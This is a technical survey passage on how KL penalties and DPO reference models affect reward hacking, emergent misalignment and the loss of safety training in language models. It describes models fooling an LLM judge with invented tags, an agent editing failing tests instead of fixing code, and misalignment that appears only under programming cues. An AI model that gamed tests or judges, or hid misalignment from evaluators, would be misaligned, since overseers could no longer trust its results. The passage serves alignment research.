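Distillation can preserve good behaviour that an earlier stage taught. *GLM-5* uses the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers, to recover skills that later stages eroded. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) merges an expert in reasoning and agentic tasks with an alignment expert trained for helpfulness, safety and conversation. This approach assumes that the teachers are safe, but they may have gone through reinforcement learning without a penalty, as some of GLM-5's did. It also matters which teacher scores which prompt. If a request to carry out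 a harmful task on a computer goes to the agentic expert, the student learns that expert's response, even if the alignment expert would have responded differently.

### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning may keep a model fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that when many policies solve a new task equally well, training on a model's own samples favours those nearest to the original model. Such training can reinforce only responses that the model already gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards the examples it is given, even those it would have been unlikely to write.

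Suppose a model solves a problem with method A 25% of the time and method B 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. If training removes the failures and keeps the ratio between the methods the same, the model uses A 83% of the time and B 17%. Its KL divergence from the original is then ln(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, the minimum for any policy that always succeeds. Fine-tuning only on examples that use method B produces a policy that also always succeeds but is 3.0 nats from the original.

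Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning and dozens with supervised fine-tuning, all without a KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. With reinforcement learning, performance on older tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but lost much more of the old skills. Forgetting increased with KL(reference || policy), the reverse of the usual penalty's direction, when measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic function of this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image classifier.

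The classifier also let them test whether closeness to the original model, rather than something else about reinforcement learning, reduced forgetting. They calculated which perfectly accurate set of labels lay nearest to the original model and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting model forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

This is good evidence about skills but weak evidence about safety. The older tasks for the language models covered common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and coding. None of them tested whether a model still refused harmful requests or avoided cheating when it had the chance. The argument also concerns only policies that earn a high reward, and the nearest of these may behave badly. If a model solves a hard programming task honestly once in 1,000 attempts but games the tests once in 50, and both earn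 full marks, the nearest policy that always earns full marks cheats about 95% of the time.

### Reward hacking with and without the penalty

Ackermann and colleagues trained models with 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems, with and without a KL penalty. The reward was either a rule-based check of the answer and its format or a score from 1 to 5 given by a small language model that could see the correct answer. The table shows how often the trained models actually solved the test problems. The last column gives results for the researchers' proposed replacement for the penalty.

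| Reward | Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the rule-based check, the penalty made the smaller model worse and hardly affected the larger one, which fits with many developers dropping it for such tasks. With the judge, the larger model lost almost all its ability unless something restrained it. Models trained without restraint learned to fool the judge with unnecessary brackets and invented HTML tags. All of these runs trained on the models' own samples, so the tendency that Shenfeld and colleagues describe did not prevent hacking. However, the models are tiny by current standards,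 and only the 0.5B results are averaged over several runs.

The penalty also helped when the reward came from a learned model. On general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano preferred a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to reference answers 26% of the time before reinforcement learning. After training, the figure was 44% without a penalty, 53% with one and 59% with gradient regularization. The researchers tuned the strength of each method and stopped each run early, so these results are close to the best case for each.

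Gradient regularization needs no frozen model. The gradient describes how the average reward responds to small changes in the weights, and the method subtracts a multiple of its squared length from the objective:

average reward − γ · (length of the gradient)²

The extra term steers training away from narrow peaks, where a slight change in the weights would lose a lot of reward. The argument for this depends on the assumption that true quality changes gradually between similar responses. Any jump in the proxy reward between two similar responses must then be an error, and a narrow peak is likely to rest on such errors. In one experiment, computing the term raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is little compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

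The proof covers policies that draw actions from a bell curve over a continuous range, not policies that write text. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method could favour a reward that is wrong across a broad region. A reward model that overrated every flattering answer by the same amount might have no narrow peak for the method to avoid.

To make rewards pessimistic, developers can train several reward models and use the lowest score, much as the pessimistic imitator does with probabilities. If three reward models give an ordinary answer 6.0, 6.2 and 5.9, and a strange one 9.0, 8.5 and 2.0, the strange answer has the higher average but the lower minimum, so it gets the lower reward. The policy can move far from its starting point wherever the reward models agree. As with an ensemble of imitators, this fails if all the models make the same mistake.

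### Was the penalty ever a safety measure?

Writers on alignment forums disagree about how much safety has been lost by dropping the penalty. One view is that the field had adopted a form of quantilization by accident. Developers added the penalty because text degenerated without it, and this also kept their models near a distribution that people knew to be reasonably safe. Because developers had not added the penalty for safety, concern for safety would not stop them from dropping it. The same argument included a warning that a model could drift far over several stages of training and still write sensible text, even if each stage penalized divergence from the previous stage's model.

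Later evidence supports this prediction, but the comparison with quantilizers overstates how conservative a KL penalty is, because the penalty restrains rare responses much less strictly than a quantilizer does.

A more hopeful view is that newer algorithms make bizarre solutions less likely even without a reference. They change the probabilities of actions a little at a time, so a model should not adopt an extreme strategy unless similar ones have already succeeded. People who hold this view concede that small changes in actions can still produce large changes in outcomes, as in the insulin example. And a model that succeeds with a mild form of cheating early in training can build on it.

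Others doubt that the penalty ever restrained plans. They argue that it works sentence by sentence, so a model can write natural paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking. Strictly, the penalty applies to the whole response, including any plan it carries out, but it is much smaller for a plan written in natural prose than for gibberish. Lambert gives 0.05 as the fixed β in one open-source training library. At that setting, a hundred tokens of gibberish, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the reference and near certainty under the policy, would add about 921 nats of divergence and reduce the reward by 46.

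Suppose an agent edits a failing test instead of fixing the code. If the reference would do this one time in 1,000, and the agent always does it but then continues as the reference would, the KL divergence is 6.9 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.35, so cheating still increases the total reward if passing the test gives a reward of 1. A β above about 0.145 would make the penalty larger than that reward, but it would equally discourage an honest solution that the reference finds only one time in 1,000.

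## What does DPO inherit from its reference policy?

DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, without sampling from the policy. It uses the frozen reference only for the probabilities it assigns to the two answers in each pair. Since the answers don't change, developers can compute those probabilities once, before training starts.

### From the optimal policy to a loss

The derivation starts from the optimal policy under a KL penalty, π\*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, give a compact version. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

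r(y) = β · ln( π\*(y)/ρ(y) ) + β · ln Z

DPO then assumes the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

When we substitute the first formula into the second, the two ln Z terms cancel, which is fortunate because nobody can compute Z. Write m for a model's log-probability margin between the preferred and the rejected answer. Training adjusts the policy to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing

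DPO loss = −ln σ( β · (m of policy − m of reference) )

The loss therefore depends on how much the policy has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so the initial loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, on every pair, even those where the reference ranks the rejected answer higher.

Suppose the reference favours the worse of two answers by 6 in log-odds, or about 403 to 1. The true reward gap is 0.4, so about 60% of raters prefer the better answer. With β at 0.1, the DPO optimum raises the better answer's log-odds by 0.4/0.1 = 4, from −6 to −2, and the policy still favours the worse answer by about 7.4 to 1. Yet the loss on a comparison where the rater chose the better answer falls from 0.69 to 0.51.

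Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, express the same optimum through the share s of raters who prefer answer a:

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = [ ρ(a)/ρ(b) ] · ( s/(1 − s) )^(1/β)

Reversing the reference's ranking in the example would require about 65% of raters to agree. Halving β to 0.05 would also reverse it, by doubling the movement to 8.

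### When the reference favours the worse answer

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that the reward gap overcomes the reference's bias only when the reference's margin is above −(r(a) − r(b))/β. The example fails this condition because its reference margin, −6, is below −4. The paper also defines an "undesirable solution space", in which the policy's margin is above the reference's but still below zero. A policy there has a lower loss than at the start of training but still prefers the wrong answer.

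With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and β at 0.1, Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of their training pairs failed the condition. The reference's margins had a standard deviation of about 47, while the average shift warranted by the rewards was only 0.20. Some of these failures probably reflect answer length rather than errors in how the reference ranks quality. Longer answers have more tokens, so their total log-probability is usually lower, and Chen and colleagues note that preferred answers tend to be longer.

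Chen and colleagues also made a much more favourable estimate, using the votes of several raters to calculate how often a perfectly trained policy would rank pairs correctly. For Zephyr-7B-DPO, the median over a range of β values was 99%, but the actual model ranked 42% of pairs correctly, or 54% after an adjustment for length. On this estimate, perfect training on the objective would correct nearly all the reference's errors, but real training falls far short of that.

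The two estimates assume very different reward gaps. An average shift of 0.20 with β at 0.1 means an average gap of 0.02. At that gap, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters would split 50.5 to 49.5. Real preferences are probably stronger than that, although a small panel that happens to agree can make them look stronger than they are. Most datasets record only one rater's choice or the majority's, so the true gaps are unknown.

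To test the effect of a bad reference directly, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the *rejected* answers from part of their data. They used the resulting model as both the reference and the starting policy, then trained on the rest of the data with its correct labels. The table compares DPO with their own method, constrained preference optimization (CPO). The scores are length-adjusted win rates against a strong baseline on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

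| Share of data used to corrupt the reference | Pairs failing the condition | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.23% | 27.60% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.48% | 27.35% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 15.98% | 24.34% |

In each row, both methods started from the same policy and used the same data, so the gap between them comes from the loss. The trend down the columns is harder to interpret, because more corruption also meant a worse starting policy and less clean data. CPO's score fell too, from 33.97% with the uncorrupted model and the same judge. The main DPO result with an uncorrupted reference, 25.09%, came from a different judge, so it doesn't show how much DPO's score fell.

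### Do DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives?

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF optimize "fundamentally different objectives" when the condition fails. But they acknowledge that the RLHF optimum prefers the rejected answer in the same cases, and defend this as the correct trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. In the worked example, RLHF with the true reward would settle at a margin of −2, as would DPO given the true proportions of votes.

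Their proof that the methods diverge starts from the RLHF optimum, raises the policy's margin slightly and shows that the DPO loss falls. The loss falls because the proof treats the preferred answer as winning every comparison. The proof never uses the failed condition, so the same step would also lower the loss on a pair that the reference ranked correctly. If 40% of raters choose the other answer and the data include their votes, those votes push the margin back down, and the average loss is lowest at a margin of −2. As Chen and colleagues point out, the two methods share an optimum, and the optimal odds become infinite only if every rater would agree.

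Most datasets have a single vote per pair, so the loss on each pair keeps falling as the margin grows. With enough training, DPO would move past −2 and eventually favour the better answer, making it *less* tied to the reference than the RLHF optimum. A reward model fitted without limit to the same vote would have the same problem, because its reward gap would grow indefinitely.

The inherited ranking is therefore a property of the KL-penalized objective, which DPO shares with RLHF. Yang and colleagues make a stronger case that the problem is hard to see in DPO, because the loss curve looks normal while the policy still ranks the wrong answer higher. Developers can detect the problem by tracking how often the policy gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

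### A training signal that fades early

Training may also stop well short of the optimum. The strength of DPO's push on each pair is proportional to

weight = σ( −β · (m of policy − m of reference) )

The gradient weight on each preference pair starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the policy's margin rises above the reference's, even if the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls this premature satisfaction. In its example, β is 1, the reference's margin is −3 and the policy's is −1, so the weight has dropped to 0.12 although the policy still prefers the rejected answer.

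How much this matters depends on β and on the size of the reference's error. In the earlier example, where β is 0.1, the weight falls only from 0.50 to 0.40 as the margin rises from −6 to −2. If the reference's margin were −50, the weight would be below 0.01 by the time the policy made the two answers equally likely. Margins of that size are common when their standard deviation is 47.

A better reference helps only partly. The same work compared three references built on Llama-3-8B, and even the strongest assigned the rejected answer a higher probability than the preferred one in about 45% of pairs. The proposed fix, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces the reference's margin with zero whenever it is negative. In the example with β at 1, this raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.73.

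Starting from the same model, policies trained with HyPO ranked 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for DPO, and a judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's 55.9% of the time. The headline result is an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on two benchmarks, but that version combined clipping with a better reference and an extra margin on every pair. On the Llama-3 models, this full method beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points on AlpacaEval 2. Removing the better reference and the margin lowered the average by 4.2 points, so clipping accounts for roughly half the gain.

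HyPO ignores the reference only when the reference disagrees with the preference label. If the label is wrong and the reference is right, HyPO pushes the policy harder towards the wrongly preferred response than DPO would. The paper acknowledges this limitation.

### When preferred answers become less likely

The DPO loss depends on the difference between two log-probabilities, so the loss can fall even when both log-probabilities fall. Suppose the preferred answer's log-probability drops from −10 to −15 and the rejected answer's from −12 to −25. The difference has grown from 2 to 10, but the preferred answer is now about 148 times less likely, and other answers must have become more likely.

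Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They reproduced it with a single prompt and one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average at its lowest point, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

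"Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" reports that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely, and traces this to how the model scores words. Each candidate word's score is the dot product of a vector for the context and a vector for that word. The training moves the context vector along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Much of what the two words share, including their negative meaning, cancels out of that difference, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

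A similar shift can undo safety training. To teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, Razin and colleagues had it write two responses to each prompt, labelled refusals as preferable, and trained it on these pairs with DPO. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training pushed one refusal down relative to another. The refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and for Gemma-2B-IT it fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

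The reference in this experiment was the original chat model, so the trained policy became much less safe than the model that was supposed to anchor it. The DPO loss uses the reference's probabilities only for the two answers in each training pair. If the policy multiplies the probability of both by the same factor, the loss does not change. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, newly harmful responses would appear among the policy's own samples, and the KL penalty would apply to them.

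In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the answers in the data. If t is the ratio π(y)/ρ(y) of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference, each answer contributes ρ(y) · t · ln t to the KL divergence. The sum over all answers cannot be negative, but a single term can, and it is lowest when t is 1/e, or about 0.37. Under the weaker objective, the optimal policy therefore cuts both the preferred and the rejected answer to 37% of their reference probability or less, as long as some answer outside the data earns at least as much reward. The freed probability goes to answers that the penalty does not cover. The DPO loss therefore permits displacement, though how far it goes in a given run depends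 on the model and the data.

SquaredPO aims to reduce displacement by replacing t · ln t with (ln t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1. When the preferred answer loses probability, the effective β for that answer rises and counteracts the fall. In tests on summarizing Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

Choosing better pairs also works. Razin and colleagues score each pair by how similar its answers look to the model:

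score = H(a) · H(b) − H(a) · H(a)

Here H(y) is the sum of the model's internal vectors as it processes answer y, and the dots are inner products. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop in refusals, and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals declined again when more were kept.

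The trouble arises partly because a comparison doesn't record whether both answers were good or both were bad. Viano and colleagues point out that training should imitate both answers if they are good and suppress both if they are bad, but DPO always pushes them apart. One of their methods adds a term that draws β · (m of policy − m of reference) towards the difference between the answers' ratings. For two equally good refusals, that difference is zero, so the term resists any change in the margin.

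Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, tested displacement in training for safety. In their runs, preferred answers lost probability under both DPO and SafeDPO, a variant that uses safety labels, and raising β did not predictably keep the policy closer to the reference. Their alternative separates the preference from the anchor:

loss = −ln σ( m of policy + τ ) + β · Σ ln cosh( ½ · ln( π(y)/ρ(y) ) )

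The sum covers the two answers in the pair, and τ is a constant that weakens the push on pairs the policy already ranks correctly. The second term is zero when the policy and reference give an answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy's probability moves away from the reference's in either direction. With this method, a larger β did keep the policy closer to the reference. Averaged over base models from eight families, the method resisted harmful requests nearly as well as DPO, gave better answers, and refused fewer harmless requests.

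DPO made these models overcautious, whereas it made Llama-3-8B-Instruct comply more. The training pairs probably explain the difference, since most pairs in the earlier experiment compared two refusals. Even the new anchor term covers only two answers per prompt. Any particular 200-word answer has a negligible probability, so the policy can still shift almost all of its probability while the term holds those two answers steady. The term can keep other answers stable only if its effect on the weights carries over to them.

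### Dropping, moving or overruling the reference

Developers have tried three main ways to deal with a bad reference. Reference-free losses remove it, trust-region methods update it during training, and constrained losses override it on pairs it ranks wrongly. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* compares examples of the first two with DPO and with HyPO, the method it introduces. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and HyPO includes the two additions described above.

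| Starting model | DPO | SimPO (no reference) | TR-DPO (updated reference) | HyPO (clipped reference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 22.6% | 27.3% | 24.9% | 32.8% |
| Mistral-7B, instruct | 35.1% | 38.4% | 36.5% | 38.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 24.3% | 30.7% | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruct | 40.9% | 46.0% | 46.7% | 49.5% |

All the alternatives beat DPO, but the benchmark measures how much a judge likes the answers to ordinary instructions. The scores are weak evidence of whether a policy still refuses harmful requests, where a loss of conservatism would matter most.

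SimPO scores answers by the policy's own average log-probability per token instead of comparing the policy with the reference, so its gradient shrinks only when the policy itself ranks the pair correctly. ORPO, another reference-free method, combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning. Removing the reference does not reliably help. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SimPO scored 25.9%, DPO 25.1% and ORPO 17.3%. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) cites evidence that a policy trained without the reference can degenerate by giving some answers extreme probabilities. These methods have no explicit measure of distance from the original model. The policy stays near its starting point mainly because the learning rate is low and the run is short, often a single pass through the data.

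Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, keep a reference but let it follow the policy. Their method, TR-DPO, either copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals or blends the two at every step:

new reference weights = α · policy weights + (1 − α) · old reference weights

In the worked example, replacing the reference with a copy of the policy at the first optimum would change the reference's margin from −6 to −2, and the next round's target would be +2. As with resets in reinforcement learning, two rounds have the same ideal result as halving β. On Reddit summaries, the method raised the win rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model by 8.4% over DPO. In a toy problem, DPO increased the probability of answers outside the data, while the method reduced it.

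Blending worked best with α between 0.5 and 0.6. At 0.6, only 1% of the original reference's weights remains in the blend after five steps. The reference is then nearly identical to the policy, so the training weight stays close to 0.5 on every pair and the updates hardly weaken. Gorbatovski and colleagues accept that this relaxes the limit on distance from the original model, and argue that moving away is "not inherently bad" if results improve. They report better scores than DPO at the same KL divergence, on measures that include harmlessness. But without a fixed reference, developers would need such evidence for each new policy.

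CPO keeps the original reference and demands a bigger improvement over it, by subtracting an extra margin inside the loss:

γ · ( 1/ρ(a) + 1/ρ(b) )

The formula is meant to push hardest on answers to which the reference assigns low probability, but taken literally, it fails for text of ordinary length. A 100-token answer with an average probability of 0.5 per token has a 1/ρ of about 10³⁰, so every pair would be pushed at full strength. A workable version needs something like a per-token average. CPO's lead over SimPO was also small with the uncorrupted reference, at 26.6% to 25.9% on AlpacaEval 2.

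Yang and colleagues also propose a stricter version, E-CPOC, which requires the policy's margin to reach at least γ on every pair, but they had not yet tested it. Its loss is the same as HyPO's with a threshold of γ, because both replace the reference's margin with γ whenever it is lower. They did test a clipped reference with a threshold of zero, which scored 23.9% against 34.0% for CPO. HyPO's results are better, so the value of clipping seems to depend on the rest of the training set-up.

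A constraint of this kind makes the policy rely more on the labels and less on the reference. In the worked example, a single rater has a 40% chance of choosing the worse answer. If the reference happened to be right, its strong preference would at first limit how far DPO moved towards the rater's mistaken choice. Under E-CPOC, the policy must favour whichever answer the rater chose.

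## Can a frozen copy of an aligned model keep later fine-tuning from corrupting it?

Companies that sell access to a language model often let customers fine-tune it on their own examples. This fine-tuning starts from a finished chat model that the company presumes to be aligned, and the threat is the new training data rather than a flawed reward. The company can keep a frozen copy of the chat model and penalize the customer's version for moving away from it.

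### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes when both the prompts and the content of the answers are outside the training domain. A model trained on bad medical advice that gives more bad medical advice therefore doesn't count. The definition also excludes increases that come from a loss of ability.

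Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law and car maintenance, and by using reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They also found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that they labelled a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from those of the misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. This suggests that narrow training on bad examples strengthens a general character that the model already represents.

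### Adding a KL penalty to fine-tuning

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a company could prevent this during training. They fine-tuned the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on four datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. One defence was a KL penalty:

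loss = prediction loss on the new data + λ · KL divergence from the original model

The software computes the KL term on the customer's examples instead of the model's own responses, so it doesn't directly measure how the model behaves on other topics. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, so they can recover the original model by switching the adapter off instead of keeping a second copy in memory.

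The test for emergent misalignment used 24 general questions (eight questions in three formats). GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. With λ at 0.1, the penalty reduced misalignment in the 7B model from 19.75% to 1.58% after training on medical data and from 25.29% to 2.21% after training on legal data. In the 32B model, it reduced misalignment from 35.42% to 2.50% after medical data and from 40.83% to 5.83% after legal data.

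The next table shows what happened to the 7B model on medical data as the penalty grew stronger.

| λ | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to new medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 19.75% | 51.73% |
| 0.01 | 15.38% | 53.43% |
| 0.03 | 10.25% | 52.53% |
| 0.1 | 1.58% | 35.77% |
| 0.3 | 0.00% | 6.60% |
| 1.0 | 0.00% | 0.79% |

Kaczér and colleagues used the last column to check whether a customer's training still had its intended effect, so they wanted it to stay high. A weak penalty halved the general misalignment without affecting the narrow task, so it did more than slow down all learning. But no setting both removed nearly all of the general misalignment and left the narrow task intact. The penalty was more selective for insecure code, where a λ of 0.03 reduced general misalignment from 4.01% to 0.54% but narrow misalignment only from 51.60% to 50.23%.

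Each of these figures comes from a single training run, and the study reports the legal result at λ = 0.1 as 2.21% in one table and 2.96% in another. Domingues and colleagues also warn that such rates depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. The fall from about 20% to 2% is too large for these issues to explain, but a gap of one or two percentage points between defences is weak evidence that one works better than the other.

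### New skills and bad habits

A KL penalty discourages any change from the original model, whether it makes the model worse or teaches it something useful. Kaczér and colleagues tested this with arithmetic in which the operators had new meanings. For example, if plus and times swap meanings, (4 + 2) × (4 ÷ 2) − 2 equals 8 instead of 10. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on three versions of this task to between 30% and 38%. With the penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training.

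The penalty did no such harm on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model answered none of them in the expected form. Fine-tuning raised the score to 41.60% without the penalty and 44.55% with it.

The original model scored about zero on both tasks, so its score could not have predicted which one the penalty would block. The difference is probably how confident the original model was. On arithmetic, it gives the usual answer with near certainty. In the Faroese test, the answer is a phrase from a passage in the prompt, so the model may already have given that phrase a reasonable probability. Suppose the training data always give one particular token and λ is 0.1. The new model then minimizes the loss by giving that token a probability of 99.6% if the original gave it 1%, but only 69% if the original gave it one in a million.

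By this calculation, the penalty should have slowed the learning of swapped arithmetic without stopping it. The length of training, or the way the software scales the two parts of the loss, may have contributed to the failure. Still, the calculation shows why it is hard to protect a model from harmful training without also obstructing other learning. A well-aligned model gives some harmful answers a probability near zero, and the penalty makes those answers hard to learn for the same reason that it makes the new arithmetic hard to learn.

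How much a KL penalty reduces performance on the new task also depends on the penalty's strength. When Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3B model on school mathematics with reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without the penalty and to 88% with a coefficient of 0.1. With a coefficient of 1, accuracy fell to 61%.

### Other defences in the same study

The study compared the penalty with four other kinds of defence. The table gives results for the 7B model, with an extra 5% of safe data in the last two rows. The arithmetic column is for the version in which plus and times trade places.

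| Defence | General misalignment, medical data | General misalignment, legal data | Narrow misalignment, medical data | Swapped arithmetic | Faroese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.75% | 25.29% | 51.73% | 30.00% | 41.60% |
| KL penalty | 1.58% | 2.21% | 35.77% | 0.00% | 44.55% |
| Activation matching | 20.21% | 26.75% | 51.27% | 29.40% | 39.45% |
| Persona vector | 0.17% | 1.00% | 29.67% | 34.88% | 48.80% |
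| Inoculation prompt | 9.75% | 16.46% | 52.47% | 34.60% | 43.00% |
| Random safe data | 4.42% | 2.33% | 52.00% | 28.52% | 40.90% |
| Selected safe data | 1.48% | 0.79% | 52.35% | 36.14% | 40.30% |

Activation matching penalizes the squared distance between the frozen and fine-tuned models' internal activations at every fifth layer. It barely helped, but this is weak evidence against the idea because the penalty may have been too small to matter. Raising its strength from 0.01 to 1.0 made almost no difference to any result, including performance on the narrow task.

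The persona vector and the inoculation prompt both push the model towards bad behaviour during training, so that training shifts its weights less in that direction. The first adds an "evil" direction to the activations, and the second adds an instruction describing the model as evil and malicious. The persona vector worked well in supervised fine-tuning, but in the reinforcement-learning test it left accuracy at 66% at a low strength and cut it to 38% at the strength used in the table.

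Selected safe data gave what Kaczér and colleagues consider the best overall result. They started with a large set of ordinary requests and good answers, then looked for the examples that an aligned model predicts much better than misaligned ones do. For each example, they computed

score = (average loss of three misaligned models − loss of the aligned model) / (loss of the aligned model + ε)

The loss is the logarithm of the answer's perplexity, and ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating. If the aligned model's loss is 0.8 and the misaligned models average 1.2, the score is about 0.5. This method uses the gap between models to choose training data, whereas a perplexity filter checks prompts under one model. The researchers created the misaligned models from the other three datasets, so none of these models had been trained on the harmful data the method was defending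 against.

Many of the top-scoring examples were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse. Training on these refusals made answers to ordinary questions less coherent, so the researchers removed them with a keyword filter. Scoring 10,000 candidates would take about 0.7 hours on one graphics processor. The result could be reused for 100 fine-tuning runs, which would take about 80 hours in total.

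The 7B results make the ranking look clearer than it is. After training with selected data, 11% to 15% of the 7B model's general answers were incoherent, compared with about 2% or less under the KL penalty. In the 32B model, adding 5% selected data left 7.89% misalignment on the medical set, more than three times as much as the penalty did, though adding 50% reduced this to 0.42%.

The frozen model can also write the safe answers itself. When the original 32B model's answers added 20% to the medical training data, general misalignment fell to 2.25% and incoherent answers to 0.40%. The fine-tuned model still learned the narrow task almost as well as it did with no defence. This method trains it to imitate the original model's examples, but doesn't penalize it for differing from the original on the customer's data.

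### Misalignment that remains out of sight

Mixing in safe data may hide misalignment instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and benign conversation. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When told to format its answers as Python strings, a format resembling the insecure code data, it gave misaligned answers 25% of the time.

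Training on benign data afterwards has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, but Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment after 10,000 when prompts contained programming cues. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason to distrust quick repairs. Its models also seemed to recover after a few good examples, but much of the apparent recovery came from differences in answer length in the training data. Once the lengths matched, models could go back and forth between aligned and misaligned.

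Kaczér and colleagues did not look for misalignment that depends on such cues. Their selected data might protect against it less well than the KL penalty does, because the data method deliberately leaves the harmful behaviour intact on prompts like the customer's. The penalty acts on those prompts, but nobody in these studies tested whether that prevents cue-dependent misalignment.

### When the penalty ends

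A KL penalty may also protect a model only temporarily. Kaczér and colleagues report a finding by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that misalignment spreads again after very little further training without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues argue that becoming harmful in general takes a smaller change to a model's weights than becoming harmful in only one domain, and that the general solution is also more stable. If so, the penalty keeps training away from a solution it would otherwise tend toward, and that solution is still easy to reach once the penalty is gone. A company that controls the fine-tuning service can apply the penalty in every run, but it loses that control once it releases the weights.

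Other unwanted traits seem to behave differently. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) studied how a student model picks up a teacher's habits from data that seem unrelated to them. In one experiment, a small model learned mathematics from solutions written in French. Averaged over training, it answered English questions in French 75% of the time, up from 5.5% before training. Applying a KL penalty only during the first of three passes through the data kept this average at 7.3% and preserved most of the gain in mathematics. When the penalty was applied only during the last pass, the average was 39.1%.

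An early penalty prevented a preference for French from developing, even though training continued without the penalty. The researchers also tried to transmit misalignment in the same way but couldn't do so reliably, so they couldn't test whether the penalty would prevent it. The preference for French may be an accidental by-product of training that later steps would not tend to restore, whereas Soligo and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is an easy way to fit the data.

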